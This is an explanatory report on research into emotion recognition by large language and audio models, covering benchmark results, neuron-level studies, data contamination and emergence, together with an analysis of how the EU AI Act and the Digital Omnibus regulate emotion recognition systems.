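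When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio, adjusting fewer than 0.15% of its parameters, its macro-F1 rose by an average of 23.7 points. It then beat the specialised models on 10 of the 30 datasets. On CREMA-D, a set of acted English recordings, its score rose from 66.2% to 91.1%, compared with 76.6% for the specialised model. *EMO-RL* (2025) also reports that Qwen2-Audio scored below the best conventional speech models before fine-tuning and above them afterwards. General speech models had thus become a good basis for specialised ones, but the best results still required labelled examples.

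Zhang and colleagues report that zero-shot models match the spread of opinions among listeners in a way that ordinary accuracy does not capture. This may give the models an advantage where listeners disagree about what they hear.

### Evidence from Schuller's own group

Schuller has co-authored three 2026 studies of emotion in speech models, all with Xiutian Zhao and Berrak Sisman. The latest, *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Koehn and colleagues, 2026), includes zero-shot scores for four open models in 12 languages. The models chose among five emotions, so random guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

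| Model | UAR, mean of 12 languages (%) | UAR, English podcasts (%) | UAR, acted German (%) | Recall for fear, mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 56.1 | 46.5 | 71.5 | 24.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 46.4 | 45.6 | 83.4 | 21.7 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 30.3 | 27.5 | 27.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 29.2 | 36.9 | 26.1 | 7.2 |

The two better models scored well above chance, so some zero-shot ability now exists. They did much better on acted German speech than on English podcasts, as specialised models also do. MiniCPM-o answered "neutral" so often that it recognised almost no fear.

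These studies mainly aimed to find out how the models represent emotion. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (January 2026), Zhao, Schuller and Sisman recorded which units inside three models were active when the models correctly recognised each emotion. For each emotion, they then switched off the 0.5% of units that responded to it most distinctly. Accuracy on that emotion fell by 12 to 15 points, while average accuracy on the other emotions changed by less than two. Switching off randomly chosen units had almost no effect.

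This is good evidence that the models have internal representations of particular emotions. But the recordings came from datasets in which the words often express emotion too, so some of these units may respond to wording instead of voice.

In the multilingual study, the units that mattered in one language mostly differed from those that mattered in another. Schuller and colleagues had asked in the disruption paper whether a single model could capture cultural differences in emotional expression, and this result suggests the answer is complicated. But Zhao and colleagues had only one dataset per language, so recording or acting could also explain the differences between languages.

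In March, Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026) applied a similar generation test to speech in *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*. They asked three open models to repeat a recording with the same words but a different emotion. The models could produce expressive speech, but they often missed the requested emotion and sometimes refused or changed the words. Amplifying the relevant units helped, and listeners preferred the adjusted version in 62% of paired comparisons, where no preference would give 50%.

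This test was better controlled than the one for faces, because its classifier had recognised 97.6% of the emotions in a sample of real recordings from the same dataset. Classifier errors are therefore a much less likely explanation for the failures.

On this evidence, "not yet changed" is too strong a description of speech as a whole, but still fair for zero-shot recognition with the models tested. None of these studies includes the strongest commercial models of late 2026, which may do better.

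### When test data may be in the training data

Schuller and colleagues admit that they cannot rule out data contamination, but in the same paper they state that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 "have not been trained on the GoEmotions dataset". They had no way to verify this, and the dataset consists of public Reddit comments.

Contamination normally raises a score, so it can't explain why the GPT models did worse than RoBERTa. If anything, the true gap was larger. Contamination is a greater problem for LLaVA's near-tie on faces, which the researchers used as evidence of emergence.

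The developers of the speech model Audio Flamingo 3 released its training data, and Zhang and colleagues found that it includes IEMOCAP and MELD, two of the standard emotion datasets they used for testing. The developers of Qwen2-Audio have not disclosed its training data.

The generation test is also weak if the generator and the classifier learned from the same examples, because their agreement may then show only that they share the same conventions. Schuller and colleagues think such overlap is unlikely because privacy rules keep most good emotional data off the open internet. That argument is weak for GoEmotions, the dataset on which they based their text classifier.

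Their choice of emotions makes contamination more likely. They used Ekman's six so that faces, text and speech would have the same labels, but these labels will also be the most common in the models' training data. They therefore call for tests on less common states and on continuous scales, such as valence (how pleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how intense it is). They write that work in this area may for now resemble a "shell game", in which researchers shuffle tools and methods until some results look convincing.

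### Emergence and the choice of metric

Schuller and colleagues write that abilities emerge once a well-trained model has enough parameters, and that this can be hard to predict. For the second point they cite *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, who instead argue that many apparently sudden jumps come from how researchers measure performance.

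If a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a whole answer of L tokens right with probability p^L. If p rises steadily from 0.80 to 0.95 as models grow, the share of correct ten-token answers rises from 11% to 60%. A metric that counts only perfect answers shows a leap, while one that gives credit for each token shows gradual and predictable improvement.

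The argument does not undermine the zero-shot scores. Amin, Schuller and their co-authors mostly use "emergence" to mean an ability without task-specific training, and a UAR of 47%, where chance is 14.3%, shows some ability however it developed. Emotion labels are also only one word long, so errors have little chance to multiply.

To support the claim that abilities appear above a certain size, researchers would need to test many sizes of the same model, preferably with a metric that gives partial credit, such as the probability assigned to the correct emotion. The disruption paper compares only two sizes of one model, LLaMA2. Going from 7 to 13 billion parameters raised its UAR from 40.7% to 42.2%, while its recall for anger rose by 25 points and its recall for surprise fell by 30.

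## Risks and the EU rules on emotion recognition

A team that no longer needs labelled data can build an emotion recognition system quickly, but in the European Union (EU) the team must follow rules written for such systems. The 2024 preprint by Schuller and colleagues covers these rules in a section called "Concerns and Regulations Have Changed", and its abstract mentions ethical and regulatory issues. Their 2026 article omits the section, and its abstract mentions evaluation problems instead. The article also adds concerns about cultural differences and demographic bias.

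Most of the omitted section interprets the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). It is broadly accurate, but it uses article numbers from a draft and leaves out some exceptions. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has since amended the Act and changed some dates. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

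| Rule | Article in the preprint | Article in the final Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of emotion recognition | 3(34) | 3(39) | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban at work and in education | 5 | 5(1)(f) | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk status elsewhere | 6 and Annex III | 6 and Annex III, point 1(c) | 2 December 2027 |
| Telling people about emotion recognition | 52 | 50(3) | 2 August 2026 |
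| Marking synthetic content | 52 | 50(2) | 2 August 2026 (2 December 2026 for systems already on the market) |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 52 | 51 to 55 | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models already on the market) |
| Exemption for research | 2(5a) | 2(6) | 2 February 2025 |

### Voice and typed words

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data are personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Schuller and colleagues conclude that systems using faces, speech or signals such as brain waves meet this definition. Physical states such as pain and tiredness do not count as emotions, so a system that only detects when a lorry driver is tired is not an emotion recognition system.

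Suppose an employer wants to know which employees are in distress. One system analyses the pitch and tremor of their voices on the phone, while another analyses the words they type to an internal chatbot. The first uses biometric data, so the AI Act bans the employer from using it unless an exception applies. Under the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, the ban does not cover inferring emotion from the content of written text, as the second system does, but it does cover inferring emotion from the way someone types.

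The ban on emotion recognition in Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act does not mention biometric data. The Commission infers from the rest of the Act that the ban covers only systems that use such data. But its guidelines are non-binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, so a court could read the ban more broadly.

Amin, Schuller and their co-authors tested ChatGPT only on text, so a system like theirs would probably not count as emotion recognition under the Act. But what someone writes can be more sensitive than how they sound. A judgement that a Reddit user is suicidal, which ChatGPT sometimes got wrong, is far more private than one that a caller is annoyed. EU data protection law still restricts the use of health data, and the Act treats AI that evaluates employees' behaviour as high-risk whatever data it uses.

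Speech models make the distinction harder to apply. A model that takes a recording as input presumably uses biometric data even if it relies mostly on the words. If the employer transcribed the call and gave a language model only the transcript, the system might fall outside the definition.

### The ban and its exceptions

The ban at work and in education has an exception for medical and safety reasons, which Schuller and colleagues do not mention. The Commission's guidelines interpret the exception narrowly. Medical reasons cover therapeutic uses, and safety reasons cover protecting life and health, but not protecting property from theft. A system for detecting burnout or depression among employees remains illegal. The preprint's introduction lists recognising depression as an application, and under these rules the same tool could be legal in a clinic but not in an office.

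Whether the ban applies also depends on whose emotions the system infers. A call centre may track its customers' anger through their voices, but not its employees'. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Sources disagree about when enforcement could begin. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives August 2025, while the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) gives August 2026. This is probably because the rules on fines started in August 2025 and those on market surveillance in August 2026. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also reports that about a year after the ban took effect, no authority had announced any action under it.

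### Could a game be high-risk?

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but normally classed as high-risk. The provider, whoever develops the system and puts it on the market, must then manage its risks, document the system and its data, allow for human oversight and monitor it after release. An outside body must also assess the system, unless the provider follows approved European standards.

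The Act exempts systems from high-risk status if they pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but never if they carry out profiling. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, which seems to include inferring a player's frustration from a camera image to adjust a game's difficulty. Schuller and colleagues therefore say it is unclear whether any emotion recognition system, even one for entertainment, could avoid high-risk status unless it used non-identifiable data.

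The final text supports their worry. A system qualifies for the exemption only if it does one of four limited jobs, such as a narrow procedural task or preparation for a human assessment, and adjusting a game does not seem to be one of them. A system that used only non-identifiable data would fall outside the definition, because biometric data are personal data, but a camera pointed at a player's face usually records personal data. The Commission's guidelines on what counts as high-risk could settle the question, but the Commission was still preparing them in May 2026.

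Game developers have time for now because the high-risk duties start 16 months later than originally planned. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. A game released in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years from duties that apply to a nearly identical game released in January 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

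### When researchers become providers

The Act does not cover AI developed solely for scientific research. But Schuller and colleagues point out that researchers who make a model available, even for free, may become its provider and take on the duties of one. They think that two universities sharing code confidentially would not be affected.

Their concern is reasonable, but the final Act gives researchers a defence that they do not discuss. To count as a provider, someone must place a system on the market or put it into service, and placing it on the market means supplying it "in the course of a commercial activity". A university group that posts a model with no commercial purpose could argue that it has not placed the model on the market. A company that then sells a product based on the model under its own name becomes the product's provider.

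The Act's separate exemption for open-source systems does not apply to those that are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules, so it covers almost no emotion recognition. The difficult cases will be groups with links to business, such as Schuller's, which has links to audEERING and SyncPilot.

### Generated content and general-purpose models

Schuller and colleagues write that any AI-generated content must be marked, including emotional samples made with LLaMA or Stable Diffusion. The final rule is narrower and requires providers of generating systems to make their output detectable as artificial in a machine-readable form, with exceptions such as standard editing. Providers whose systems were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

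That extra time did not apply to the other transparency duties, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. So since August 2026, organisations have had to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. The duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, as the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha explains in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* (2025). The duty protects everyone exposed to the system, including people who never chose to use it.

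Companies that provide general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested them and publish a summary of the training content. The summary may help researchers check for data contamination, though it need not list every item. Companies have further duties for the most capable models, because the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses "systemic risk". Schuller and colleagues list data governance and interpretability among these duties, but the duties in the final Act are to test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

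### Mind reading and mind writing

In the preprint, Schuller and colleagues also warn against "(Full) Affective Mind Reading" and "Affective Mind Writing" when discussing physiological signals such as brain waves, heartbeat, sweating and breathing. People can control their faces and voices, for example by smiling when they are sad, but bodily signals may reveal what they are hiding. Schuller and colleagues say this makes privacy and data security especially important. They do not define "mind reading" or "mind writing". Presumably, the first means inferring feelings that a person has chosen not to show, and the second means using technology to change what the person feels.

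Their experiments tested neither, because the labels recorded only the emotion that observers perceived or that a prompt requested. Physiological signals are also ambiguous, since a fast heartbeat can come from fear, excitement or climbing the stairs. The warning about full mind reading therefore applies to future systems. The 2026 article still predicts foundation models for physiological data but omits the warning.

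Data security alone would not prevent mind reading, because it keeps outsiders away from the data but still lets the employer or company running the system learn what the person feels. The Act restricts the inference itself, and its definition of biometric data includes physiological characteristics.

The Act covers mind writing in less detail. It bans subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques, but only if they materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A chatbot that used emotional language to make a lonely user more attached to it would break this rule only if it met those conditions, whether or not it used biometric data.

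### Are the restrictions worth the cost?

Schuller and colleagues mention concerns that current foundation models do not meet all of the Act's requirements. They describe the result as accepting slower innovation, particularly in Europe, in return for the highest safety and ethical standards. They do not estimate the size of the slowdown or call for weaker rules.

EU lawmakers have since conceded part of the point about cost, acknowledging in the Digital Omnibus that compliance has been a heavier burden than expected, partly because technical standards were late. They postponed the high-risk duties but left the emotion recognition ban unchanged. When the Commission consulted Member States for its first review of the prohibitions, most of those present saw no need to amend the list. But they also said they had too little experience to judge it, so their view is weak evidence that the ban works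 well.

In the Act's explanatory recitals, lawmakers give two main reasons for restricting emotion recognition. They argue that the technology is unreliable because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that this can lead to discrimination. They also point to the imbalance of power at work and in education, where people may find it hard to refuse.

Better models would weaken the first argument but strengthen the second, because an accurate system gives an employer more power over employees than an inaccurate one. The argument from power could therefore justify the workplace ban even if recognition were perfect. But the ban has no exception for consent, so it also rules out systems that some employees might welcome. Lawmakers would presumably reply that an employee cannot easily say no to an employer.

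### Culture and demographic bias

In the 2026 article, Schuller and colleagues say that cultural differences in how people convey emotion might limit where a single ready-made model can be used. Their experiments could not test this because the real comments were in English and every test used Ekman's categories, for which they cite a 1971 paper, "Constants across cultures in the face and emotion". A test that uses the same seven labels everywhere cannot show whether people in another culture would divide emotions differently.

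They also plan to use the human ratings, once they have them, to test the generated faces for bias across the 18 demographic groups.

The existing images may be too few for such a comparison. There are 1,360 photorealistic faces, or about 76 per group if they are evenly spread. For two groups of n images each and an accuracy of about p, the smallest difference that would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level is roughly

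d = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

At the classifier's 35% accuracy on these faces, d is about 15 percentage points, so the test would detect only large biases. Comparing only the three skin tones, with about 453 images each, would lower d to about 6 points. Single emotions are even harder to compare. For example, the 3D style has only 40 disgusted faces, about two per group.

The filtering could also hide bias. If the generator failed more often for older women, for example, the annotator would have removed many of those failures from the dataset. To detect this, the researchers would need to count the rejected images for each group. Adding more faces to the dataset would be expensive mainly because people would have to rate them.

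Tests on real people raise a privacy problem because they may require sensitive data such as ethnic origin. The Digital Omnibus allows providers and deployers to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and where other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. Generated faces could be useful for a first check, but they cannot establish that a system works equally well on real people, because the classifier's accuracy varied widely with image style alone.
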